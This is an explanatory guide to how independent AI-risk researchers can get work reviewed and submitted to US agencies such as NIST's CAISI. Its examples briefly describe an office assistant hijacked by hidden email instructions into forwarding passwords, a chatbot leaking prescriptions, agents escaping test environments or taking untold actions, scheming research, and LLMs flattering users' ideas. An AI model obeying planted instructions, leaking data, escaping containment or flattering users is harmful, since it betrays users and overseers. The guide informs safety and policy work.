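# How independent researchers can get ideas about AI risk vetted and passed to policymakers

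## What has to happen before an outsider's idea reaches a policymaker?

Research on AI risk studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control, and what developers and governments could do about it. Many of the people who do this research are backed by a university, an AI company, a think tank or a government body. Independent researchers, such as someone living on a one-year grant or an engineer who writes papers in the evenings, have no employer or host institution that vouches for their work. They may be as able as anyone with a university post. But when a paper comes from a university, a busy reader knows that somebody hired the researcher and will be embarrassed if the work is wrong. Without that assurance, the reader has to judge the paper itself or find someone who can.

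A policymaker is a legislator, official, political adviser or member of their staff who can shape a law, rule, standard or budget. Staff are included because an aide usually reads a proposal before the legislator does, and the legislator may never read it. Vetting means having competent people assess whether an idea is correct, new, workable and relevant to a decision. A channel is any route that gets an idea vetted, passed to a policymaker, or both.

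Vetting an idea and passing it on are separate jobs, and newcomers to policy often confuse the two. A journal's reviewers can find a paper sound without any official ever hearing of it. A US agency's docket, the public file that holds a notice and the comments on it, accepts careless comments along with careful ones, so the government can receive an idea that nobody has vetted. Posting a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, does neither job by itself, because nobody is obliged to check it or read it. Vetting should normally come first, since an official who repeats a claim that later proves wrong will remember who supplied it.

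An outsider's idea can go to several kinds of public or private body. An agency carries out laws and writes detailed rules or guidance under powers granted by a legislature. A legislature passes laws, sets budgets and questions the executive. An advisory panel is a group of appointed experts who advise a government or an international body but do not make its decisions. A government research body tests technology, develops measurements or funds studies, and usually cannot compel companies to act. A think tank studies policy from outside government and promotes its conclusions to people in government. Some bodies fit more than one category. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency, but its AI unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models and writes voluntary guidance, so an outsider with a technical finding can treat CAISI as a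 research body.

### Four kinds of idea

Four invented researchers each have something different to offer policymakers. Marta has a measured result. She gave an office assistant built on a language model 500 emails containing hidden instructions from an attacker, and in 31 cases the assistant forwarded a stored password. Owen has a technical method that needs few resources to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Ruth proposes a rule requiring any company whose AI agent breaks out of its test environment to tell a named regulator within 72 hours. Tomas has evidence of an actual hazard. He has found a phrasing that makes a pharmacy chain's live chatbot show him other customers' prescriptions.

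Marta needs someone to repeat her experiment, first with her emails and then with different ones. Her result is a claim about how one system behaves and does not establish what any government should do about it. Owen needs his method tested on models he did not use while developing it, preferably by people who want to find its flaws.

Nobody can vet Ruth's rule by replicating it. She needs a lawyer who knows what existing reporting duties cover and an official who has run an incident desk. Even then, part of the question is a political judgement about how much burden on companies the reports are worth. Tomas's case differs from the others because patients are exposed to the flaw while he waits. Somebody has to confirm it quickly and tell the company that can fix it, and the details should stay private until the company has done so. Tomas can't wait for full vetting before he passes on the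 evidence, and a public docket would be about the worst place to send it.

Papers often combine an experiment with a proposed law. A reader who can judge the experiment may not be qualified to judge the law, and may reject both because the law looks naive. Splitting the paper in two lets each part go to people who can assess it.

### Four tests, and who can apply them

People who could have done the work themselves should judge whether an idea is correct. Another experimenter would ask Marta whether her hidden instructions resemble real attacks and whether she ran the assistant with the settings that offices use. For a rule, reviewers would check the diagnosis, such as whether companies in fact keep quiet about escaped agents and whether a legal duty would change that. Lawyers, economists and people who study regulation are better judges of this than machine-learning researchers are.

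Novelty matters differently to a journal and a legislature. Specialists who follow the literature can tell Owen whether his method already exists under another name, in which case he has little to publish. Ruth needs someone who knows the current statutes and the bills under discussion. A similar bill may help her, though, because an aide who hears the same proposal from three unconnected people has more reason to take it seriously, and legislators like to back measures that already have support. She should say whose proposal it is and bring something its supporters lack, such as evidence.

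A person working alone is badly placed to judge whether an idea is practical, so it helps to ask the people who would have to carry it out. Engineers know whether a company could run Owen's method on every new model at a bearable cost. Officials know whether the regulator Ruth has named has the legal power to demand reports and the staff to read them. Her 72-hour deadline may suit a large developer with an incident team, but it could still achieve nothing if reports arrive on a Saturday and no one at the regulator is there to read them.

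The last of the four tests is whether the idea bears on a decision that someone is about to make. Technical expertise doesn't help here, so the judge should be the official drafting the document, the committee's staff, or a lobbyist or think-tank analyst who closely tracks upcoming decisions. This test also takes the least effort to try early, often just reading a notice or sending one email, but a researcher absorbed in getting the work right can easily leave it until the end.

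Marta's result could pass the first test and still fail the last. In January 2026 CAISI published a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a US agency asks anyone for evidence or views without proposing a binding rule. The notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 9 March and said that later submissions "may not be considered". Suppose that Marta's finding answers one of the agency's questions and two other groups have repeated it, but she sends it on 20 March. The delay doesn't make the finding any less true. The staff may still read it, but they don't have to, and they may finish their work without it.

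She could also submit on time but to the wrong call for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft issued on 24 November as Special Publication 2400-801, is open for comments until 22 February. In AI evaluation, "uplift" usually means the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance in planning a cyberattack. Even a solid finding about an assistant that leaks passwords would have no obvious place in those comments.

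### Searching for US calls after the change from "AI" to "SI"

The "SI" in that draft's title stands for "super intelligence", so a researcher who searched only for "AI" could have missed it. The new wording comes from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies need not change regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents that they have already issued.

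Federal material therefore now uses both "AI" and "super intelligence." NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) was given that name on 30 September 2026, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the old name. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anyone looking for open calls should search for both terms and both names of the center, and should spell out "super intelligence" because "SI" has long meant the International System of Units at NIST.

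The change also makes it easy for people who write about AI risk to be misunderstood. They usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human beings at nearly everything, but in the order it means anything that meets the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, including a program that scores loan applications. An author who warns an agency about superintelligence in the older sense should define it in the first paragraph.

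A comment that uses the term "AI" breaks no rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), that the order puts no obligation on private parties, carries no penalty and changes no statute. But under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm advises companies to consider their wording when they respond to agency requests, and to keep a statute's own words when they cite it. An independent researcher can easily follow the same advice by giving both the old and new terms at first use.

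More changes may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission did not immediately give details, and the options the newspaper describes concern publicly traded companies.

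### Is the shortage in ideas or in political will?

People who work on AI governance disagree about how much this vetting matters. Some, mostly advocates, say the field already has more good proposals than it can deliver and that political will is scarcer. They argue that a useful safety technique can spread among engineers with little promotion because developers want products that behave well, but that the companies a useful rule would bind oppose it from the start. The rule also has to compete for attention with everything else on an aide's desk.

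Advocates roughly estimate that an aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If AI is one of 20 topics in an area, it gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year, before interruptions. These inputs are guesses, but changing them by a factor of two or three would still leave no time for a 50-page paper. Advocates also point to measures that specialists have urged for years and governments have been slow to require, such as screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures lack a legislator to take them up, and another study would not provide one.

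Political interest also comes and goes for reasons unrelated to the quality of research. Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, contrasts two summits in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but at the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone sees three ways to work when interest is low. People can try to raise it, by persuading decision-makers directly or through the wider public. They can take interest as fixed and look for proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve an existing government goal, such as preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, though she insists that the second benefit be genuine. Or they can draft policies now for when interest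 returns. It may have returned already, at least in the United States, where the Associated Press wrote in November 2026 of growing public anxiety over reports of out-of-control AI agents.

The opposing view is that weakly tested ideas are the real problem. Some advocates express the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so good ideas are worth nothing without advocacy. By the same formula, stronger advocacy for a harmful idea does more damage. Suppose a law requires companies to test each model before release, but later models keep learning after release. The test results would no longer describe the system in use, yet the certificate would still reassure officials and the public. Laws are hard to repeal, and few legislators can spot this kind of flaw themselves. Failed predictions also do harm, because an official who has heard a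 confident warning that proved wrong will discount the next one, even if it comes from someone else.

Advocates have a good argument for requiring incident reports and outside testing before there is proof of whether current safeguards are adequate, because these measures produce the evidence needed to find out. The argument is much weaker for a rule that would write a particular technical method into law.

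Neither camp has measured which papers or meetings changed a decision, and several of the people who argue for more advocacy run advocacy groups, as they acknowledge. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by considering how thoroughly an idea has already been examined. When specialists have studied a measure for a decade, another paper adds little, but another competent advocate may add a lot. An independent researcher, however, is most likely to have a new proposal that nobody else has examined. Without outside review, Ruth could spend a year seeking meetings about her 72-hour rule, only to learn in the first one that the regulator she named has no power to receive the reports.

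## Who will check the technical work of a researcher with no institution?

Quite a few people will check an independent researcher's work if the researcher asks in the right place. A specialist may read a draft as a favour. Forum readers criticise posts, conference reviewers write reports, and at least one nonprofit pays experts to evaluate papers that no journal has accepted. A policymaker can conclude much more from some of these checks than from others.

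| Check | Who reviews | What they look at | Usual wait | Cost to the author | What a pass tells a policymaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal criticism | One specialist | Whatever the author asks about, and anything else that looks wrong | Days to weeks, often with no reply | Nothing | Little, unless the specialist agrees to be named |
| Forum post | Moderators, then any reader | Moderators judge whether the post deserves readers' time; readers may attack any part of it | Days | Nothing | Critics had a chance to object in public |
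| arXiv preprint | An endorser and volunteer moderators | Whether the paper belongs in the field | Days, plus the search for an endorser | Nothing | The paper looks like research, but nobody has verified it |
| Workshop | Two or three volunteers | Relevance and plausibility | One to two months | Often a registration fee | A few specialists thought it worth discussing |
| Main conference or journal | Usually three volunteers, plus an editor or senior reviewer | Evidence, novelty and importance | Three months to a year | Registration and travel for a conference; many machine-learning journals charge nothing | Specialists read it and found no flaw bad enough to reject it |
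| Paid public evaluation | Experts whom the evaluating body pays | Strengths, weaknesses and usefulness | Months | Nothing, if the body takes the paper on | The reviewers' reasons, which anyone can read |

### Checks to run before asking anyone

Scientists now receive so many mistaken claims of discovery that a lone researcher should look hard for faults in their own work before contacting one. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* is a September 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It is for people who have developed an idea in long conversations with a large language model (LLM) that keeps telling them the idea is important. The post lists warning signs that include invented terminology, a mixture of several fields, words such as "recursive" and "quantum", and an author who has never published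 peer-reviewed work in the area. The last sign also fits many capable independent researchers, so a match is only a reason to test the idea.

The quickest test is for the researcher to give a write-up to a different leading LLM that has never seen the idea, from a new account or with memory and personalisation switched off. The prompt should ask for a critical analysis of the work's validity, novelty and mathematics without revealing that the researcher is the author, because models tend to flatter authors. Eggsyntax adds that the researcher should decide how much weight to give the answer before seeing it, and should not take a critical answer back to the original model, which will probably explain the criticism away.

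For a slower test, the researcher states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could disprove it, and preregisters the prediction and planned analysis (that is, records them publicly before collecting data). Owen, who has a method for telling whether a model has detected a test, would write down how often he expects the method to be right on a model he has never tried, and what score would count as failure. If the idea survives, eggsyntax recommends writing the shortest, clearest version possible, linking to the data and preregistration, and politely asking for feedback.

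The evidence that the first test works is thin. Eggsyntax tried the prompt on three posts that LessWrong had rejected, and the models mostly gave low marks for validity, though they rated one post full of jargon more favourably. A commenter ran it on an essay they described as crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the essay excellent, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty. Newer models may be less prone to undeserved praise, but it makes sense to ask several and respond to the harshest review. Another commenter pointed out that models readily agree that an idea is new, so it is better to ask them to search for earlier work on the same problem.

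Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the post, thought the experimental test was its weakest part. He wrote that scientists also make exploratory observations, build equipment, explain existing results and find simpler theories that make the same predictions, often without a hypothesis or an experiment of their own. He considered preregistration admirable but said work can be science without it. He also worried that readers would feel the standards were meant to win an argument against them. He would rather ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the test, reasoning that people fooled by a model would assume any exemption applied to them.

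Steiner has the better account of science, and his question suits AI risk, where researchers do much good work by analysing incidents or working out how a safeguard could fail. But he also conceded that a preregistered experiment can convince sceptics without much work on their part. Unknown authors badly need that, so they should run an experiment if their idea allows one.

### Asking a specialist, or a forum

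A specialist can find in ten minutes an error that would take the author a month to notice, but the request has to be small. Marta, whose office assistant forwarded stored passwords, could send one page and ask whether her hidden instructions look like the ones real attackers use. A researcher can answer that email between meetings, but will probably not read a 40-page draft sent with a request for "any thoughts".

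A researcher who emails a stranger is at a disadvantage even if the email is good. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that somebody he already knows is "just so much easier", because he has to check a random person from the internet. The best people to contact without an introduction are those whose work the draft builds on, since they have a reason to care whether it is right.

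Posting on LessWrong reaches many specialists at once. Its moderators screen a newcomer's first post before it appears, and a public page lists the posts they have rejected, with reasons. These include that the writing seems to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap" and that a model wrote all or much of the text. Newcomers can read some of the rejected posts to check quickly whether their own draft resembles them.

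The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, only admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. According to Transformer, people usually earn it by posting a lot of very good alignment work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. That is unusually fair to people without institutions, but it takes a long record of posts, so it won't help somebody with a single finding to report.

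A forum post can be better vetted than many published papers if it attracts detailed objections and its author answers them, but a post with no comments hasn't been vetted. Posting on a forum can also hurt a researcher's reputation outside the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to see its users as confident beginners. An official may react the same way, so it is safer to use the forum to find mistakes and then send the official a corrected paper.

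### Getting a preprint onto arXiv

Most machine-learning researchers put their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server. Until January 2026, a first-time author usually needed only an email address from a university or research institute. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January, authors who have not already posted in a section have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have claimed an existing arXiv paper as co-authors can sometimes get an automatic endorsement, but only if they also have an institutional email address, so an unaffiliated newcomer has to find an established author to endorse them.

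The search works as follows.

1. The author starts a submission, and arXiv issues a six-character code for the endorser to enter.
2. The author looks up arXiv papers that the draft cites. A link at the bottom of each abstract page shows which of its authors can endorse.
3. The author emails one of them with the draft and the code. ArXiv considers it inappropriate to write to large numbers of endorsers at once or to ask the same person repeatedly.
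4. The endorser checks that the paper suits the section and that the author knows the basic facts of the field, then approves or refuses.

ArXiv endorsers don't have to read the paper closely or check that it is correct. ArXiv also keeps their decisions private, so an endorsement can't serve as a credential. New authors at universities now need an endorsement too, but most have a supervisor who can give one.

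Some people never find an endorser. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes challenging arXiv's endorsement requirement, disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation, and reports that arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". This single, self-published account gives only one side of the exchange, but it suggests that appealing to arXiv's support staff is a poor use of time. Researchers without an endorser can still post the paper on their own website or submit it to a journal.

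An endorsed paper then goes to volunteer moderators, who may decline it. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, described their work to Singh (2025) as "career review" rather than peer review. A moderator quickly checks whether the author knows the field's literature and methods. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong fails because it doesn't address physicists' reasons for thinking he was right. A paper that claims to have solved alignment without citing any earlier attempts might fail in the same way.

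arXiv also restricts some types of paper. Its help page *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things it doesn't usually take. On 31 October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Acceptance at a workshop generally isn't enough. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. Neither type had ever been on the official list of accepted content, but moderators had let in the few good ones they received. Then LLMs made reviews easy to mass-produce, and many of the new ones were little more than annotated lists of references.

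The rule is a serious obstacle for the many independent researchers who write about AI policy. Ruth's argument for reporting escaped AI agents within 72 hours is a position paper, so arXiv's computer science section won't accept it until another venue has. But the rule does not apply to research on AI's social effects. If Ruth collected 40 past incidents and measured how long companies took to disclose them, she would have a study that moderators could consider. She could publish the argument separately on SSRN, a preprint server popular with law and policy scholars.

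Physics Today reports that since 11 February 2026, authors who submit in a language other than English have had to include a full English version, whereas an English abstract used to be enough.

### How machine-written papers have raised the load

ArXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, according to Singh. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that the monthly total passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, up from about 15,000 a month in 2020. Some of that growth comes from people doing more research, but the share of papers that arXiv rejects has also climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg attributes the surge mainly to new submitters, not to established authors who have lowered their standards.

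During a hike, Ginsparg saw his son ask an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced instructions for submitting to arXiv and a formatted paper with figures and references but no technical content. Moderators used to take clear prose as a sign of careful work, but Ginsparg now thinks it may even be a sign of the opposite. He told Singh that the bad papers often make grand claims in the abstract and never return to them in the conclusion.

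The change hurts honest newcomers, who look to a moderator like the group that sends most of the junk. To stand out, they can state a narrow claim, release the code and data, and say in the conclusion exactly how much of the claim held up, since better prose won't set them apart.

ArXiv also bans authors for one year if their papers contain obvious unchecked LLM output, a policy that the chair of its computer science section, Thomas Dietterich, announced in May 2026, according to 404 Media. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover LLM instructions to fill in real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as saying the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. After the ban, authors can post new papers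 only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

An independent researcher under such a ban might lose the only outlet that other researchers follow, while a professor would still have colleagues, seminars and a university website. Researchers without an institution should therefore open every reference and confirm that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it, which takes perhaps an afternoon.

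Invented references are still rare, but they are increasing quickly. A count reported by The Next Web found at least one in about 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, screened its 2026 submissions for invented references. According to Meiklejohn's *Science at LLM Speed*, software flagged suspicious references, senior reviewers examined them, and the conference's leaders checked them again. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fake before normal review. The software also flagged some real references, including works with translated titles, so people had to check each accusation.

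Conferences have responded to the shortage of reviewers by requiring authors to review. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, required every author to register as a reviewer or senior reviewer from January 2026 (*Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR*, 2025). It rejects papers unread if their authors miss the registration deadline, and authors who don't deliver their assigned reviews on time can lose access to the reviews of their own paper. A lone author should expect to spend several days on this work.

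### What a workshop or journal adds

A commenter on the LessWrong post about imagined breakthroughs had been developing a theory across several fields with an LLM's help. The commenter had written to experts, who never answered, and didn't want to publish the idea openly in case it was good. They decided to write it up for peer review because reviewers would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it. Peer review appeals strongly to researchers without contacts because an editor who sends a paper out for review has to find someone to read it, whoever wrote it.

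The easiest place to start is a workshop, a small meeting, usually attached to a large conference, where people present short papers and unfinished work. Workshop reviewers are more forgiving than those of the main conference, and the author can meet specialists who didn't answer emails. Owen might learn in one afternoon that somebody tried his method in 2024 and found it failed on larger models.

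Main conferences and journals have higher standards. Many machine-learning venues hide authors' names from reviewers. This helps outsiders, because experiments suggest that reviewers favour authors they know. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a free journal that takes submissions all year, is a particularly good fit. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a modest result can be accepted if the author doesn't overstate it.

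Policymakers may still give too much weight to a paper's acceptance. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, writes that most machine-learning reviewing is shallow. Ideally a reviewer would rerun the experiments, check each step of every proof and search for earlier work. In practice, he writes, most read the paper quickly, take its claims at face value and rely on their own patchy knowledge of the literature, and some do less than that. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviews to ChatGPT, and that a major conference has condemned the practice in its ethics rules.

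If a journal accepts Marta's paper, a few competent people found her account believable, but they probably didn't repeat her experiment by sending emails to her office assistant. If a second group repeats it and gets a similar number of leaked passwords, that is much stronger evidence, even if neither group has published in a journal.

Raffel expects mediocre papers to overload conferences within a year or two, but he also hopes that LLMs can make reviews more thorough. Coding agents could reimplement a method from the submitted paper and try to reproduce its results, which human reviewers rarely have time to do. Independent researchers can already run this check on their own work. If an agent given only the paper can't reproduce the main result, the author should find out why before submitting.

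Paid evaluation is a newer alternative. The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays specialists to assess papers that are already public and posts their reports and ratings online. It doesn't publish the papers itself, so authors can still submit them to journals. The published criticism is more useful to a policymaker's aide than a journal's acceptance alone, because it shows which parts of a paper the experts doubted. The Unjournal concentrates on economics and other quantitative social science, so it would suit Ruth's study of disclosure times better than Owen's detection method.

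### Do AI safety researchers avoid review?

Many AI safety researchers with good contacts skip peer review by choice. An article in Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field, argues that this has made the field insular, with people who share offices, donors and friends checking one another's work and giving their favourite ideas too little scrutiny. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream venues and so keep reinventing existing methods. In a paper the article quotes, researchers compare recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with flawed research on ape language 50 years ago. They worry that close-knit researchers who already expect rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

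Researchers who don't publish in academic venues usually say the process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years doesn't want to spend a year on formatting and revisions. When Krueger asked non-academic researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, they also said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers and were too busy.

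One researcher who replied to Krueger had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. He argued that preparing a conference paper can halve the research some people get done, and that he had reached far more readers through blog posts and emails to neuroscientists than he would have through journal articles. A critic answered that few people are so persistent, that early-career researchers need a record outsiders can recognise, and that reviewers would quickly reject much of what appears on forums because somebody has already done it.

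The critic's advice is better for an independent researcher. Speed is a reason to share a result before it is reviewed, but not to skip review, since an author can post a preprint and submit the same paper to a journal in the same week. The people who defend skipping review also tend to have colleagues who read their drafts. A researcher working alone has no such colleagues to replace the journal's reviewers.

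Government deadlines sometimes leave no time for review. If Marta had finished her experiment in January 2026, no conference could have finished reviewing it before CAISI's deadline of 9 March. She could still have sent the result on time, told the agency that nobody had reviewed it yet, and included the 500 emails and her code so that its staff could run the test themselves.

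## What happens to a comment sent to a government agency?

A US agency that proposes a binding rule has to consider the comments people send, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. An agency that only asks for information owes commenters little beyond what it promised in its notice. The same applies to researchers who send comments to CAISI, because it writes voluntary guidance.

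### When an agency proposes a rule

An agency's rules bind people much as laws do. Agencies usually make these rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, with its legal authority, its reasons and a deadline for comments, often 30 or 60 days away.
2. Anyone can send a written comment. Commenters don't have to be experts, lawyers or US citizens.
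3. Agency staff sort the comments and consider them. They may keep the proposal, change it or drop it.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation that responds to the significant comments.
5. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and people it harms can challenge it in court.

Most federal agencies must use regulations.gov to publish their proposed rules and the comments they receive, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence about AI that commenters give US agencies. A researcher can therefore read what companies have told an agency before writing a reply.

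Roughly, courts treat a comment as significant if it would, if true, give the agency reason to change the rule. The agency can answer many such comments together, and it can reject them all if it gives sensible reasons. Suppose an agency proposed that companies report an escaped AI agent within 30 days. If Ruth, who favours 72 hours, writes only that 30 days is far too long, the agency can dismiss her comment briefly. If she attaches a study of how long companies took to disclose 40 past incidents, the agency has a factual claim to address, and a court could fault it for failing to do so.

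### What changes when an agency only asks for information

An agency usually issues a request for information (RFI) before it has drafted anything, and often no rule follows. Commenters may find it easier to influence staff who have no draft to defend. But agencies have a duty to respond to significant comments only in rulemaking, so an agency can read every reply to an RFI without publishing a response.

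Agencies also invite comments on drafts of voluntary guidance, as NIST is doing until February with its draft on uplift. Commenters can suggest changes to particular sentences, but the staff don't have to explain why they reject a suggestion.

CAISI's call for views on AI agents is a useful example because enough time has passed to see what came of it. NIST promised in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to consider all relevant comments received by the deadline of 9 March, 60 days after publication. It said that the responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations, measurement methods and guidelines. In an announcement a few days later, NIST (2026) said more firmly that the input would inform future voluntary guidelines. Neither the request nor the announcement entitled commenters to a reply.

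The RFI had 24 lettered questions in five groups:

- the security threats that are peculiar to AI agents, and how they are changing
- the controls that developers and users could adopt, and how mature those controls are
- ways to assess how secure a particular agent is
- ways to restrict and monitor the environment in which an agent works
- everything else, including research priorities and where government help is most urgent

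CAISI picked out nine of the 24 questions for people with limited time, none of them from the last group. It also asked everyone to say which questions they were answering. The *NIST RFI Response* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, follows the numbered topics and gives priority to those nine questions. Large companies were selective too. Intel, for example, addressed only the last group.

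The subject was narrower than the title suggests. The agency wanted information about AI agents that can change something outside themselves, for instance by sending an email or altering a file. It did not want comments about chatbots that don't act on their own, or about criminals using agents for cyberattacks.

Marta's experiment fits the notice well because CAISI named indirect prompt injection, which is what security researchers call hidden instructions like hers. She could answer question 1(a), on threats specific to agents, in a page. Ruth's reporting rule would probably get less attention, since the closest question is 5(b), on where government should work with the industry, and CAISI didn't mark that question as a priority. Tomas's leaking pharmacy chatbot would probably have been out of scope.

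CAISI took comments only through regulations.gov and asked people to submit once. Anyone relying on research that isn't widely available was supposed to attach a copy. But NIST said it would post every relevant comment unaltered, so if some of Marta's emails still work against the product, she should leave them out and say so in her comment.

### What became of the comments on AI agents

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments but didn't say how they defined "substantive." They write for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. The comments they link to have serial numbers up to at least 532, so CAISI probably received several hundred submissions, most of which they left out of the count.

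The think tank lists about 70 filings it found noteworthy. Nearly all come from companies, trade associations, think tanks and university groups, though a few come from small projects. The list reflects only the think tank's judgment, so an independent researcher can't learn from it what CAISI's staff thought of the other filings.

Most of the organisations wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents rather than build a new one. They broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. Several argued that users shouldn't rely on a model to refuse malicious instructions, and two think tanks cited attacks that got past such defences more than 90% of the time. A comment from Marta saying that hidden instructions can hijack an agent would have added nothing. The rate at which her assistant leaked passwords might have been worth reading because it is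 a measurement.

An unusual point can stand out when many commenters agree. Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one filer, a trade association for app makers, that directly warned that guidance written for companies with enormous resources could shut out small developers. They gave the issue its own section in their review. They also argue that voluntary NIST standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, because courts may use them to judge negligence, and insurers and government buyers may require them. If they are right, even nonbinding guidance is worth commenting on.

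NIST published a summary of the comments it received, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting agents. Commenters also agreed that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST's web page for the summary is dated 18 May, ten weeks after the comment deadline. Peter Cihon, one of the summary's five authors, was also the contact person named in the RFI.

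The comments' effect on guidance is much harder to determine. In October 2026, NIST's CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document gives developers ten voluntary practices for handling cases in which an AI agent in training or evaluation takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The agencies built the practices on existing NIST cybersecurity frameworks, as most commenters on the RFI had wanted NIST to do with its guidance on agents.

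The match doesn't prove much, because NIST tends to build on its own frameworks anyway. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies also drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and on feedback from members of a task group in a NIST consortium. The document defines an AI agent in almost the same words as the RFI, which CAISI wrote before anyone commented.

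Comments may also have influenced NIST's plans for its main guide to computer security incidents. Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that existing federal definitions of an incident don't suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST is now considering a second part of the guide to cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. However, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) connects this work with a workshop in May that drew more than 400 participants. In July 2025, six months before the RFI, the White House had also told NIST to work on AI incidents. The workshop and the White House's instruction could explain the plans without the comments.

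A commenter who wants more influence can stay involved after the deadline. While the RFI was open, NIST (2026) also invited comments on a paper about how agents should prove their identity, and said CAISI would hold listening sessions from April. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans a standing community of people interested in AI incidents to exchange lessons and inform future publications. Someone who has already sent a useful comment has good reason to ask about joining.

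### Who gives agencies evidence about AI

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington made the most direct study of the comments people send to agencies about AI. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related notices and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. In each case, the agency had later published a response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which the researchers analysed 2,664.

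The researchers removed most of the other comments, 10,452 in all, because they ran to less than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of these. The researchers relied on earlier work suggesting that such comments rarely contain much substance. They removed another 582 because they came from mass campaigns, had little text that software could read, or were supporting files rather than comments.

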